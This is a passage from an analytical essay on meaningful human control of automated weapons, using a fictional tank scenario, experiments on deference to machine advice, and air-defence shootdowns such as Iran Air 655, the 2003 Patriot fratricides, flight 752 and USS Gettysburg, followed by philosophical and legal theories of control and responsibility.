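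People may also defer to advice whether or not it comes from a machine. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their choice. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The dilemma had no correct answer. The study also had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

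### Rejecting good advice

If a commander refuses a correct cue, the shooter can fire again. Kahn and colleagues call such refusals "algorithm aversion" and cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988, as an example. They report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials for both cadets and the public, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice didn't make them better at accepting good advice.

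The 45% appears misleading because it seems to count everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, including people who were already right. Only about half the advice was correct, so 45% of all trials would be about 90% of the trials with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

Holbrook and colleagues' figures roughly suggest that participants deferred to the robot about 53% of the time when they had initially been right and about 72% when they had been wrong. This assumes they were as accurate before the robot disagreed as they were overall. By this estimate, people rejected the robot's advice more than a quarter of the time when it was correct, even in an experiment known for showing too much trust.

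### A hundred cues, ten of them wrong

Suppose that over a long operation the subsystem gives the commander 100 cues for return fire, and 10 of them point to the wrong house. A commander with enough time catches half the errors and approves 5 wrong shots. A commander who is short of time catches a tenth and approves 9. The table adds three other commanders.

| Commander | Wrong cues approved | Right cues refused | Share of shots at the wrong house |
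|---|---|---|---|
| Has time to look | 5 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 95 (5.3%) |
| Short of time | 9 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 9 of 99 (9.1%) |
| Distrusts the subsystem | 5 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 5 of 77 (6.5%) |
| Approves everything | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Tosses a coin | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 5 of 50 (10%) |

All five formally authorised every shot, and a log of approvals would contain nothing irregular. Yet the hurried commander made the shooting only slightly safer than approving everything would have. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to UN talks, which similarly said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises little if any judgment. The delegation used this to argue for judgment in place of control, and added that people can also exercise judgment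 through automation.

To assess a commander's judgment, an army would have to count both the errors the commander catches and the correct cues the commander refuses. The first count isn't enough by itself, because a commander who decided by coin toss would catch about half the errors. Correct refusals and mistaken ones are hard to tell apart in combat, where nobody may ever learn whether a cue identified the house a rocket came from. An army could count them in exercises by planting known errors among the cues and giving crews realistic time limits.

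### A measure of the commander's share in the outcome

Douer and Meyer propose a number for how much a person contributes to what a weapon does. They base it on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. For a weapon that recommends and a person who decides, their measure is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

- Z is the outcome, which is either "fire" or "hold fire".
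- Y is the machine's recommendation.
- H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows only how often the weapon fires. It equals −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome.
- H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once that person also knows what the machine recommended.

The person's share is 0 if the recommendation always determines the outcome, and 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't help to predict the outcome.

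Suppose the machine recommends firing half the time, and the commander follows 95% of its recommendations, both to fire and to hold fire. The weapon then fires half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05), or about 0.29 bits. The commander's share is therefore about 0.29. If the commander followed 99% of recommendations, the share would be about 0.08.

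Douer and Meyer use the measure to show that a sensible person's share shrinks as machines improve, because deferring to a more accurate machine is the rational choice. They model an operator who has independent information to weigh against the machine's recommendation. In their example, the operator's share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero once the machine is more than three times as good. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and may leave operators blamed for outcomes they barely influenced.

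Their model also suggests that the commander's share would increase with information the subsystem may not have, such as a report from the infantry or a view of smoke. A commander who sees only the subsystem's picture can add very little. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the model some support. It reports an experiment in which people's measured share was mostly close to the prediction, except when less accurate people used an accurate system.

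The measure doesn't show whether the commander decided well. A commander who decided by tossing a coin would score 1, the maximum. One who checked every recommendation carefully and found them all correct would score 0, the same as one who pressed the button without looking. If the machine recommended fire every time, as with the 100 cues, knowing the recommendation wouldn't help predict the outcome, and both the careful commander and the hurried one would score 1.

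Douer and Meyer could reply that their weapon model assumes a rational operator, which excludes deciding by coin toss, and that their measure is meant to capture causal influence rather than the quality of decisions. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing designs, assuming operators do their best, than for finding out whether a particular operator did. The current version also ignores time, so it can give consent and a veto the same score even when the operator is too busy to respond.

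### What the war in Ukraine has done to human review

The Lieber Institute's article argues that approving each attack requires a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Jamming routinely cuts the link, so some drones complete the attack by themselves. The operator's role may then end when the drone locks on to its target, hundreds of metres before impact. Operators also report more engagements than they can properly review. The article argues that approvals given in seconds often pass off the machine's judgment as a human decision.

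The jamming argument is strongest for remote weapons and weaker for a commander who sits in the same vehicle as the gun. The arguments about time and attention apply more directly to tank commanders, because they may also be dealing with drones, a moving vehicle and the radio.

The Cipher Brief raises the concern that, at high volume, tired analysts may "rubber-stamp" recommendations, making validation a fiction. At its peak, the Avengers software identified 12,000 assets a week, or one every 50 seconds, day and night. A single analyst would have 50 seconds to review each, while 30 on duty at once would have about 25 minutes. The risk is serious, but the article doesn't give the number of analysts or their error rate, so it doesn't show how often review fails.

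It adds that rubber-stamping has already occurred in Gaza, but the evidence is disputed. Kahn and colleagues think early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases for suspected combatants, were probably wrong to claim that operators had only seconds to decide. They think the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, giving operators more time would not have solved the main problem, because the commanders' threshold had already determined which names appeared on the screen.

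The Cipher Brief also points out that requiring human approval can get people killed. If a person must approve every interception during a mass drone attack, some drones will get through before approval comes. This is a good reason to let the tank's interceptor act against a rocket without approval, but it doesn't justify automatic return fire, because the crew often has other ways to protect itself.

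### Slower fire, better screens and limits by zone

The Cipher Brief recommends reserving human consent for slow decisions with high stakes. Returning fire into a village has high stakes, and the crew can often delay it. Suppose a shooter in a house needs 15 seconds to reload and the tank can reverse behind a wall in 8. The commander may then have a minute to study the house and speak to the infantry. The crew is also under less pressure to shoot first if the tank's automatic interceptor can stop a second rocket. But while the commander waits, the shooter may escape or fire at the infantry, who can't shelter behind the tank's armour once it has moved.

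Better screens could help the commander use the available seconds well. Cowen and Williams want displays that set out the steps of a decision and make the operator question the machine's answer. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently, whereas explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. In the tank, the screen could show the general direction of the launch and prompt the commander to mark a window before it displays the subsystem's estimate. The commander could then compare their own choice with the estimate. This might take another 3 or 4 seconds, so it suits a tank behind a wall better than one in the open.

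The Lieber Institute's article instead proposes relying mainly on its map of temporary autonomy limits, which commanders would set for each cell of the battlefield before the fighting. Testers would also certify how far each weapon could be trusted with each kind of task. A weapon with a good rating might attack a defined type of target by itself in an empty field, but a cell with a hospital would require a higher rating or direct human control. The weapon would carry the map and a clock, so it could follow the limits even if the enemy jammed its communications link. Armies already make similar use of no-fire areas and "kill boxes", which are areas they open and close to attack.

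For the tank's return fire, such a map could let the commander give a broad approval for open fields but require a close look before any shot into the village. According to the article, a weapon shouldn't operate autonomously in a cell if its own position is too uncertain. A tank would need the same rule for its target's position. If the estimated launch point may be off by 10 m and the neighbouring cells have stricter limits, the gun must aim at least 10 m inside every boundary. In a square cell 50 m wide, that leaves a square 30 m wide, or about a third of the area.

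Larger cells would waste less space, but they would put inhabited houses and enemy positions under the same limit. Smaller cells create more work. A village 500 m square contains 100 cells of 50 m, so if each limit lasts an hour, somebody has to renew one every 36 seconds. According to the article, human decisions about cells can be kept to a scale people can review, and software should draft the maps once it classifies cells better than people do. At that rate, the officer approving the drafts would have little more time to check the software than the hurried commander has to check a cue.

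## Air-defence accidents that show where authorisation fails

Experiments can't fully show how people use authority over an automatic weapon, because volunteers in a laboratory never believe that a missile is about to kill them. The best available record comes from air defence, where crews on ships and in ground batteries have combined automatic functions with human authority for decades. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can often establish what the screens displayed, who gave the order and when. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), at least 89 militaries use air-defence systems with automatic functions.

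These crews' weapons usually reach much farther than a tank's. Even Goalkeeper, a Dutch automatic gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles, has a range of 2 km and a response time of 5 to 6 seconds, according to Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021). A captain with long-range missiles can have minutes to decide and a control room full of people to help, while a tank commander has seconds and two or three crew members. But at long range a crew usually has to judge a target by its track on a screen.

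The most important difference between air defence and a tank's interceptor is that an air-defence target may have people on board. The interceptor normally destroys something with nobody on board, and only the tank's return fire is aimed at people. An air-defence missile can hit a cruise missile or an airliner, so its crew has to make a decision that could kill people, as return fire could, sometimes nearly as fast as an interception.

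### USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and weapons, had measured the airliner correctly. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* summarises the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter, perhaps to attack.

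Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes one way the crew got the wrong figures. Captain Will Rogers asked about the airliner by its track number, 4474, but the computer had already merged that track with one from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, and was using the frigate's number, 4131. It had given 4474 to an American jet elsewhere. Rogers was told "descending, speed 450 knots", which was true of the jet, while the airliner was flying at 360 knots.

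The first public account contained similar errors. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, said that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 mph. Fogarty found that it was climbing at 400 to 475 mph. Crowe's figure fits the other jet's speed of 450 knots (about 518 mph) better than the airliner's.

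The crew also misremembered the aircraft's identification signal. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Crew members recalled a Mode II reply, which only military aircraft give, but Snopes reports that every console showed Mode III, which both military and civilian aircraft use. The cruiser sent seven warnings on emergency frequencies but none on the air traffic control frequencies that an airliner would have been most likely to answer.

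Rogers had the authority to fire, and he told his superior, an admiral on another ship, what he intended. The admiral agreed, provided that Rogers warned the aircraft first. Two people therefore approved the shot, but the admiral relied on what Rogers told him. According to Fogarty's report, Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while also directing the fight with the gunboats.

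The captain of USS Sides had correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner, using a less capable radar. He saw a steady climb and no signals typical of a fighter. But he assumed that the Aegis cruiser had a better picture, so he didn't pass on his assessment. The cruiser's own computer also held the correct answer, but the man deciding whether to fire didn't get it from either source.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

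During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and therefore as a threat to the battery.

The crew could fire in self-defence without asking anyone, and had about a minute to decide. They knew that the computer had classified the track as a missile and that their IFF query had gone unanswered. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's study of this accident and the later one involving USS Gettysburg, reports that American investigators thought the Tornado's IFF was probably not working.

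The British board of inquiry also looked at what people had done before that minute. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were too broad for Iraq, where Shukla says nobody expected such missiles. The battery also lacked the communications equipment to give its crew a wider picture of the airspace. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Shukla quotes a Patriot platoon leader who thought the simulated battles were unrealistic and said "all it trains you to do is just react".

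The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down over central Iraq on 2 April. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons. A battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because Patriot radars close together were interfering with one another. An officer at the battalion's headquarters ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready.

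The officer had the authority to permit fire and believed a missile was seconds away, but apparently didn't realise that the order would make the battery fire. Something similar could happen in the fictional tank. If the commander takes a sector off standby just to be prepared, the subsystem may immediately fire at a drone it has already classified as hostile.

### Flight 752 over Tehran

On 8 January 2020, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American forces. Its air-defence units were expecting retaliation, but the authorities had left the airport open.

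Iran's Civil Aviation Organization published its final report in March 2021. According to the report, the crew of a Tor launcher, a vehicle with its own radar and short-range missiles, had moved it during the night and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was south-east of the launcher and flying north-west, but it appeared to be south-west of it and flying north-east, towards the capital.

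The operator reported the target over the radio network, but the message never reached the coordination centre. Under the unit's procedures, he needed the centre's permission to fire. He fired without it, about 20 seconds after sending the message and 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft, and fired again about half a minute later.

In June 2021, a Canadian government forensic team, working from intelligence and public information without access to the crash site or witnesses, agreed that the operator had probably acted on his own and mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. It found no evidence that senior officials had ordered or planned the attack. But it criticised Iran for offering little evidence for its explanation and for mostly blaming those at the launcher. In the team's view, the mistake would not have happened without the recklessness and incompetence of the authorities,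 who had left the airspace open and managed their air defences badly.

The two accounts largely agree about what the operator did, but disagree about who was responsible and how much the misalignment explains. A misaligned launcher rotates the operator's whole picture, but it doesn't alter a target's speed, height or rate of climb. Iran's commanders said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Cruise missiles usually fly low, and this aircraft was climbing steadily. So even if Iran's account of the launcher is true, the operator had correct information that counted against his conclusion.

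The claim that permission was missing is harder for outsiders to check, because Iran controlled the radio recordings and the witnesses. If the account is accurate, Iran's rules required consent before firing, but the launcher could fire without it.

### USS Gettysburg

The most recent of these accidents involved modern identification equipment and an experienced navy. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was commanding air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthi movement in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the carrier's group for hours. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December, the cruiser fired a missile at each of two American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed its target after the crew had ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other aircraft.

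Citing the Navy's investigation, Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser's systems had tagged the jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". People on board believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. In Shukla's chronology, the cruiser detected the two tracks about a minute before it fired the first missile, and fired the second about 40 seconds later. Two other officers took part, but the captain made the decision.

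He was missing a lot of information. The cruiser's IFF had failed an average of 11 times a day during the previous week, and Shukla counts five more failures in the last five hours that nobody reported to higher command. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the people on watch didn't know the IFF wasn't working. Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also been unreliable. The crew had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.

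The carrier had better information. The first jet was descending to land, at 2,000 feet and 300 knots, and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. But the cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that night's strike on the Houthis. According to Shukla, its crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, and the slides didn't include the plan for the fighters defending the group.

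The group operated by what the Navy calls command by negation, in which a subordinate commander acts unless a superior forbids it. The captain could therefore fire on his own authority, but the group's staff could veto the decision. Air Force Times reports that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. By then the cruiser had already fired its second missile, less than a minute after the first, so the staff's veto had prevented neither launch.

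The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, but that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little training together, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which seems to mean that nobody there challenged the captain's understanding of the situation strongly enough. A Navy official told TWZ that the IFF fault affected other ships too, and another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

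### Where each decision went wrong

The four cases include five shootdowns, and most of them had several causes.

| Aircraft | Wrong or missing machine output | Wrong human reading of correct data | Lost contact | Poor training or settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Computer reused a track number | Crew thought a climbing airliner was descending | Frigate's captain didn't share his view | Warnings not sent on air traffic control frequencies |
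| Tornado | Aircraft classified as a missile | None found | Battery lacked communications equipment | Criteria too broad; training to react fast |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Missile displayed that didn't exist | None found | None found | Automatic mode on when launchers became ready |
| Flight 752 | Direction wrong by over 100 degrees | Operator misjudged a climbing aircraft | No reply from the coordination centre | Launcher not realigned |
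| F/A-18, 2024 | IFF and data link unreliable | Crew took jets coming in to land for missiles | No order to cease fire for almost five minutes | Little training with the group |

Requiring a person to approve each shot would not have prevented most of these deaths, because a person decided to fire in four of the five shootdowns. The captain of the Vincennes also had his superior's agreement. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to refuse, and the captain of the Gettysburg could have held fire.

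The rule might have saved the pilot of the F/A-18 in 2003, because the battery fired on an order that nobody meant as permission to fire. But the officer believed a ballistic missile was coming and might have approved the shot if the battery had asked. The extra seconds would have helped only if someone had used them to find out that there was no missile.

The operator who shot down flight 752 broke a rule that required approval from the coordination centre before firing. A lock that kept the launcher from firing without a code from the centre would have enforced that rule. An enemy could then have disarmed the launcher by jamming the radio, but that objection was weaker next to a civil airport with airliners taking off. The authorities could have accepted that risk and fitted the lock, or closed the airport and left the launcher able to fire without a code.

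A second opinion could have helped in most of the cases if it had come from someone with different information. Rogers's superior added little because he relied on the cruiser's report, whereas the captain of the Sides had his own radar. On the night of the Gettysburg accident, the carrier's approach controllers were talking to the aircraft that the cruiser was about to attack. The infantry could provide that second opinion for the fictional tank.

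Approval may also have prevented accidents, but these are much less visible than the ones that happened. The Gettysburg targeted a third F/A-18 but didn't fire at it, and the published accounts don't explain who or what stopped the shot. A list of shootdowns is incomplete evidence about human control because it leaves out such cases. When a crew refuses to fire at a friendly aircraft, the aircraft lands and there may be no investigation.

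### Bode and Watts on the operator's role

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined more closely four that brought down civilian airliners or friendly aircraft. They argue that accidents like these result from a long shift in the operator's job from active control to passive supervision, as designers gave more tasks to machines. They call the resulting role "minimal but impossibly complex".

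The machine detects, tracks and classifies the target, which leaves the person only to confirm or stop the shot. This minimal role is very demanding because the person has to notice, in seconds and under attack, the rare occasion when the machine is wrong. To do that, they need to understand how the machine classifies targets, which they are unlikely to learn by watching it work correctly.

Bode and Watts think human control has become "meaningless" in two senses. During an engagement, the speed and complexity of the system can prevent the operator from deliberating. Over decades, armies have come to regard this small role as normal, without any government openly deciding that it is enough. They worry that this unspoken standard will weaken attempts to write a stronger one into international law.

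They propose three conditions for control in a specific engagement. The operator must understand how the system makes its targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, must understand the situation, and must be able to scrutinise what the machine proposes instead of trusting it too much. They also say the operator must be able to abort the attack.

The Tornado case supports their argument best. The missile crew had a minute to question the machine's classification, but their training discouraged them from doing so. They apparently didn't know that a change in the aircraft's path could change the classification, which is the kind of weakness the first condition covers. The watch on the Gettysburg also failed this condition, because they didn't know that the ship's IFF had stopped working.

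The Vincennes case fits Bode and Watts's argument less well. The ship's system had the correct speed and altitude, and the crew was large, busy and actively involved, but they misjudged the situation while trying to work it out for themselves. Part of the problem was that people had to relay numbers by voice from one part of the system to another. A more automatic display that showed "climbing" in large letters beside the aircraft might have saved 290 people. This doesn't refute Bode and Watts, since a confusing system also prevents people from understanding the situation, but it does mean that less automation would not always be safer.

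The captain of the Gettysburg had a real decision to make, but he depended on automatic identification that had failed without his knowledge. He already had all the authority he needed, so giving him more would have made no difference.

### Successes, human errors and missing data

Defenders of automated air defence can reply that a study will inevitably find serious problems if it selects systems because they shot down the wrong aircraft. To judge whether automation makes air defence more dangerous, a study would also have to count the missiles that automated systems stopped and the mistakes people make without them.

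People also misidentify aircraft on their own. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, identified them by eye as Iraqi and shot them down, killing 26 people. No automatic system classified the helicopters or recommended the attack. Unlike these pilots, the control-room crews in the other cases could not see their targets directly.

Air defences have also had substantial successes. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion, when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. In the Red Sea, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times by the time of the Gettysburg accident, according to Air Force Times, and TWZ reports that over 30 American warships took part in the fighting. Fortune (2024) reports that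 American ships and aircraft had already shot down several drones and a cruise missile on the night of the accident. Waiting for certainty about every track could have let one of them through, killing far more people than were in the two jets.

But the conclusion depends on what the shootdowns are compared with. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, about one for every 20,000 coalition sorties. Counted with the nine missiles, however, those aircraft were 2 of 11 targets, or nearly one in five. Neither figure is a proper error rate, because many of the sorties never came near a Patriot battery and 11 targets are too few to show how the system would perform in another war.

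The settings were dangerous partly because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. The Defense Science Board's figures show more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. Crews had trained for heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation would be fatal, but were working among large numbers of their own aircraft. Suppose a battery sees 4,000 friendly aircraft and one missile, and wrongly classifies 1 in 1,000 of the aircraft as missiles. Its screen will show five missiles, four of which are friendly aircraft. A crew that trusted the machine and fired would usually be firing at a friendly aircraft, even though the machine had classified 99.9% of the aircraft correctly.

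Outsiders most need to know how often crews catch such errors. Two systems, for example, may each have shot down one friendly aircraft, but the first misclassified ten and its crews stopped nine of the shots, while the second misclassified one and its crew approved the shot. Their accident records would be identical, although only the first system's crews caught any errors. Telling the two systems apart would require a log of every threat the machine declared, what the crew decided and what the object turned out to be. As with the tank's cues, the log would also have to include the correct warnings that crews rejected.

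Researchers outside government have nothing close to this. Watts and Bode warn that many of the capabilities in their catalogue are secret, that public descriptions of automatic functions are vague and sometimes contradictory, and that they don't know the rules of engagement under which crews use the systems. For example, they describe the operator of the French Crotale missile system as having a time-limited veto, but the description they quote shows only that the operator can override the software's choice of sensor. It doesn't establish whether the operator can stop a shot.

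Watts told the British parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that public sources generally can't verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. He wanted governments to publish more about that role, and suggested as a possible model an American presentation, given at UN talks, on the guns that protect bases from rockets and mortars. A description of how people are supposed to use a weapon would be useful, but it wouldn't have revealed that the Gettysburg's IFF was failing 11 times a day or that a Tor launcher in Tehran could fire without permission. Both facts became public only after the weapons had hit the wrong aircraft.

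## What would make human control of the whole engagement meaningful

In most of the air-defence accidents, someone could have held fire but lacked a fact or had misread one. The power to hold fire is therefore not enough for meaningful human control. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what else is needed, and some of their tests give different results for the fictional tank's two responses.

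### Responding to people's reasons

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designed or uses the system to understand what it can do and to know that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. The "system" includes the people and organisations around the machine, and neither condition requires anyone to approve a particular shot.

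One way to check for tracking is to change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the tank behaves differently.

| Fact that changes | Stopping the rocket or a drone | Return fire |
|---|---|---|
| The infantry move from 30 m away to 5 m | Changes only if someone puts their sector on standby | Changes if the crew see them near the line of fire |
| The approaching drone belongs to the infantry | No change if the subsystem has only the drone's track | Doesn't arise |
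| A child appears at the shooter's window | No change, and none needed for the interceptor | Changes if the commander or gunner sees the child |
| The shooter drops the launcher and surrenders | No change, since the rocket is already in flight | Changes if the commander or gunner sees it |

The rocket interception meets the test fairly well, apart from the danger to the infantry. Fire at the drones does badly because the subsystem would treat friendly and enemy drones alike. Return fire passes only as long as the crew are looking at the right house. If the cue is one house off, they will respond to a child in the window of the wrong house and fail to notice one next door.

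Tracing is harder to satisfy for the interception than it looks, because there may be no single person who understands the effects. The engineer knows how far fragments fly but not where the infantry are, while the commander knows where the infantry are but may not know how far fragments fly. An army could fix this easily by teaching commanders the safe distance. For return fire, the commander would also have to know how far off the estimated launch point can be.

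The main difficulty with tracking is that people's reasons conflict. The crew have a reason to want the gun to fire at a drone over the village, and the villagers have a reason to want it silent. In the earlier example, the subsystem fired when the penalty for endangering the village was 4.9 and held fire when it was 5. The subsystem responds to the villagers' safety at both settings, so both seem to pass the test. The test can expose a machine that ignores the villagers, but it doesn't establish how much weight their safety should get.

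### Different levels for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that human control should prevent breaches of the law of war when the machine fails, leave somebody accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. They doubt that one rule can do this for every weapon, because a rule strict enough for a machine that searches for targets among civilians would be needlessly strict for one that stops incoming rockets.

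They propose that, by default, a weapon must stay at the top two of their five levels, where a person selects the target or chooses among several that a program suggests. States would agree exceptions internationally, based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Consent might be enough for targets that planners know in advance, or for other targets in a structured setting once a person has confirmed that no civilians are there. A veto might be enough for weapons that defend vehicles or sites with people in them, such as Phalanx. They rule out the fifth level, in which nobody is involved after activation.

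This makes the commander's approval of return fire insufficient in one common design, in which the program marks one window and waits for approval. The shooter is a target of opportunity in a village, so the default applies, and this design is at the third level, one level too low. The crew would have to find the shooter themselves or choose among several marked windows. The rule is demanding, but it fits what the experiments found about people who receive a single recommendation and can't check it.

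The interception formally fits the exception for vehicles. But nobody can veto an interceptor in 1.2 seconds, so in practice the subsystem works at the fifth level, which Amoroso and Tamburrini exclude. They could answer that a crew supervises the subsystem over a whole patrol and can switch it off between attacks, much as crews supervise Phalanx. But this is weaker than the power to abort an attack, which is how they define the level that the exception permits.

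Their rule on learned software would make it harder for a tank to defend itself. They want any weapon that uses "learned decision-making" to be under more human control, because its behaviour is harder to predict. If an interceptor's software is trained on examples, as Rafael's reported use of AI in Trophy may involve, the rule pushes interception towards levels of control at which the incoming rocket would hit before anyone had made a choice. Either the exception for vehicles has to override this rule, or armies have to keep such software out of interceptors. The exception also has no condition about the vehicle's location, so it applies equally to a tank in an empty desert and a tank beside infantry.

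The differentiated approach also gives diplomats a lot to negotiate, because every army would argue that its own weapon deserved an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini instead expect it to make agreement easier, since states that own weapons like Phalanx could more easily accept a strict default if they knew they could keep those weapons. They may be right about agreement on the principle, but the detailed rules would still take years to negotiate.

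### Design, planning and risk

In *Coupling Levels of Abstraction in Understanding Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* (2021), the philosopher of technology Steven Umbrello argues that in much of this debate, critics wrongly imagine a weapon as separate from the planning that sends it out and the engineering that limits what it can do. He combines these two sources of control. Military planners decide the objective, the area and the rules, while designers apply Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions to the machine. He concludes that with both in place, even "full" autonomy is no longer a problem.

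His account suits the interception, because planners can foresee that someone will fire a rocket at a tank, and they can decide where the infantry should walk and which way the interceptors may fire. It suits return fire much less, because no planner chose this house as a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this objection to a similar approach that they attribute to the Netherlands, in which commanders exercise control while planning. They call that approach largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity and deeply problematic where civilians are present.

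The Gettysburg accident also poses a difficulty for Umbrello's account. The carrier group had planned the night's strike, but the cruiser that fired on the returning jets took no part in the planning. He could fairly reply that the planning failed, and so, on his account, control failed too. But on that reply, planning counts as control only if the plan reaches the crew and still fits the situation when they act on it, and somebody has to check both.

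Tim McFarland, a legal scholar, treats a person's ability to intervene as a form of risk management. On this view, an army should keep human intervention where it prevents more harm than it causes. Requiring consent before stopping the rocket would let the rocket hit, so that case is easy to decide. Return fire is harder. The distrustful commander in the earlier example prevented 5 shots at the wrong house but refused 18 correct cues. Those refusals are worthwhile if a shot at the wrong house is at least 3.6 times as bad as leaving a shooter free to fire again. That condition seems easy to meet when a working interceptor can stop a second rocket.

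Better software could reverse the result. If the same commander prevented only 1 wrong shot and still refused 18 correct cues, the ratio would rise to 18, and the calculation might favour removing the commander. Anyone who thinks a person must decide whether to kill, however accurate the machine, will then reject the method. The method also needs error rates that, judging by air defence, nobody outside government has and armies may not collect.

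### "Command" as a replacement for "control"

A 2026 proposal would replace the word "control" with "command". The change has some appeal because nobody in the tank steers the interceptor. An army commander sets an aim and limits, provides the means and answers for the result, while subordinates work out how to achieve the aim. "Command" would also direct attention to orders given before the attack, which investigators can read afterwards.

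But soldiers under command usually understand the aim and may notice when an order no longer serves it. They must refuse a clearly criminal order, and they can go to prison for what they do. A gunner told to suppress fire from a building will hold fire if a child appears at the window, whereas a subsystem with the same instruction will do so only if someone gave it the ability to recognise a child and a rule to stop. The word therefore fits best where the machine needs the least judgment, as with the rocket. It fits worst with a broad approval of return fire, where it would suggest that the machine has the judgment of a junior officer.

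### Criminal, command and state responsibility

Suppose two things go wrong in the fictional engagement. The subsystem's gun fires at a journalist's drone, and a stray round kills a villager. The commander then approves return fire at the wrong house, and a family dies.

Criminal responsibility belongs to individuals and usually requires a guilty mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, usually requires intent and knowledge. To convict the commander of the war crime of attacking civilians, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander intended to attack them. A commander who honestly believed that the shooter was in the house lacks that intent, and even a commander who was careless probably lacks it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in some cases, and national military law may punish negligence.

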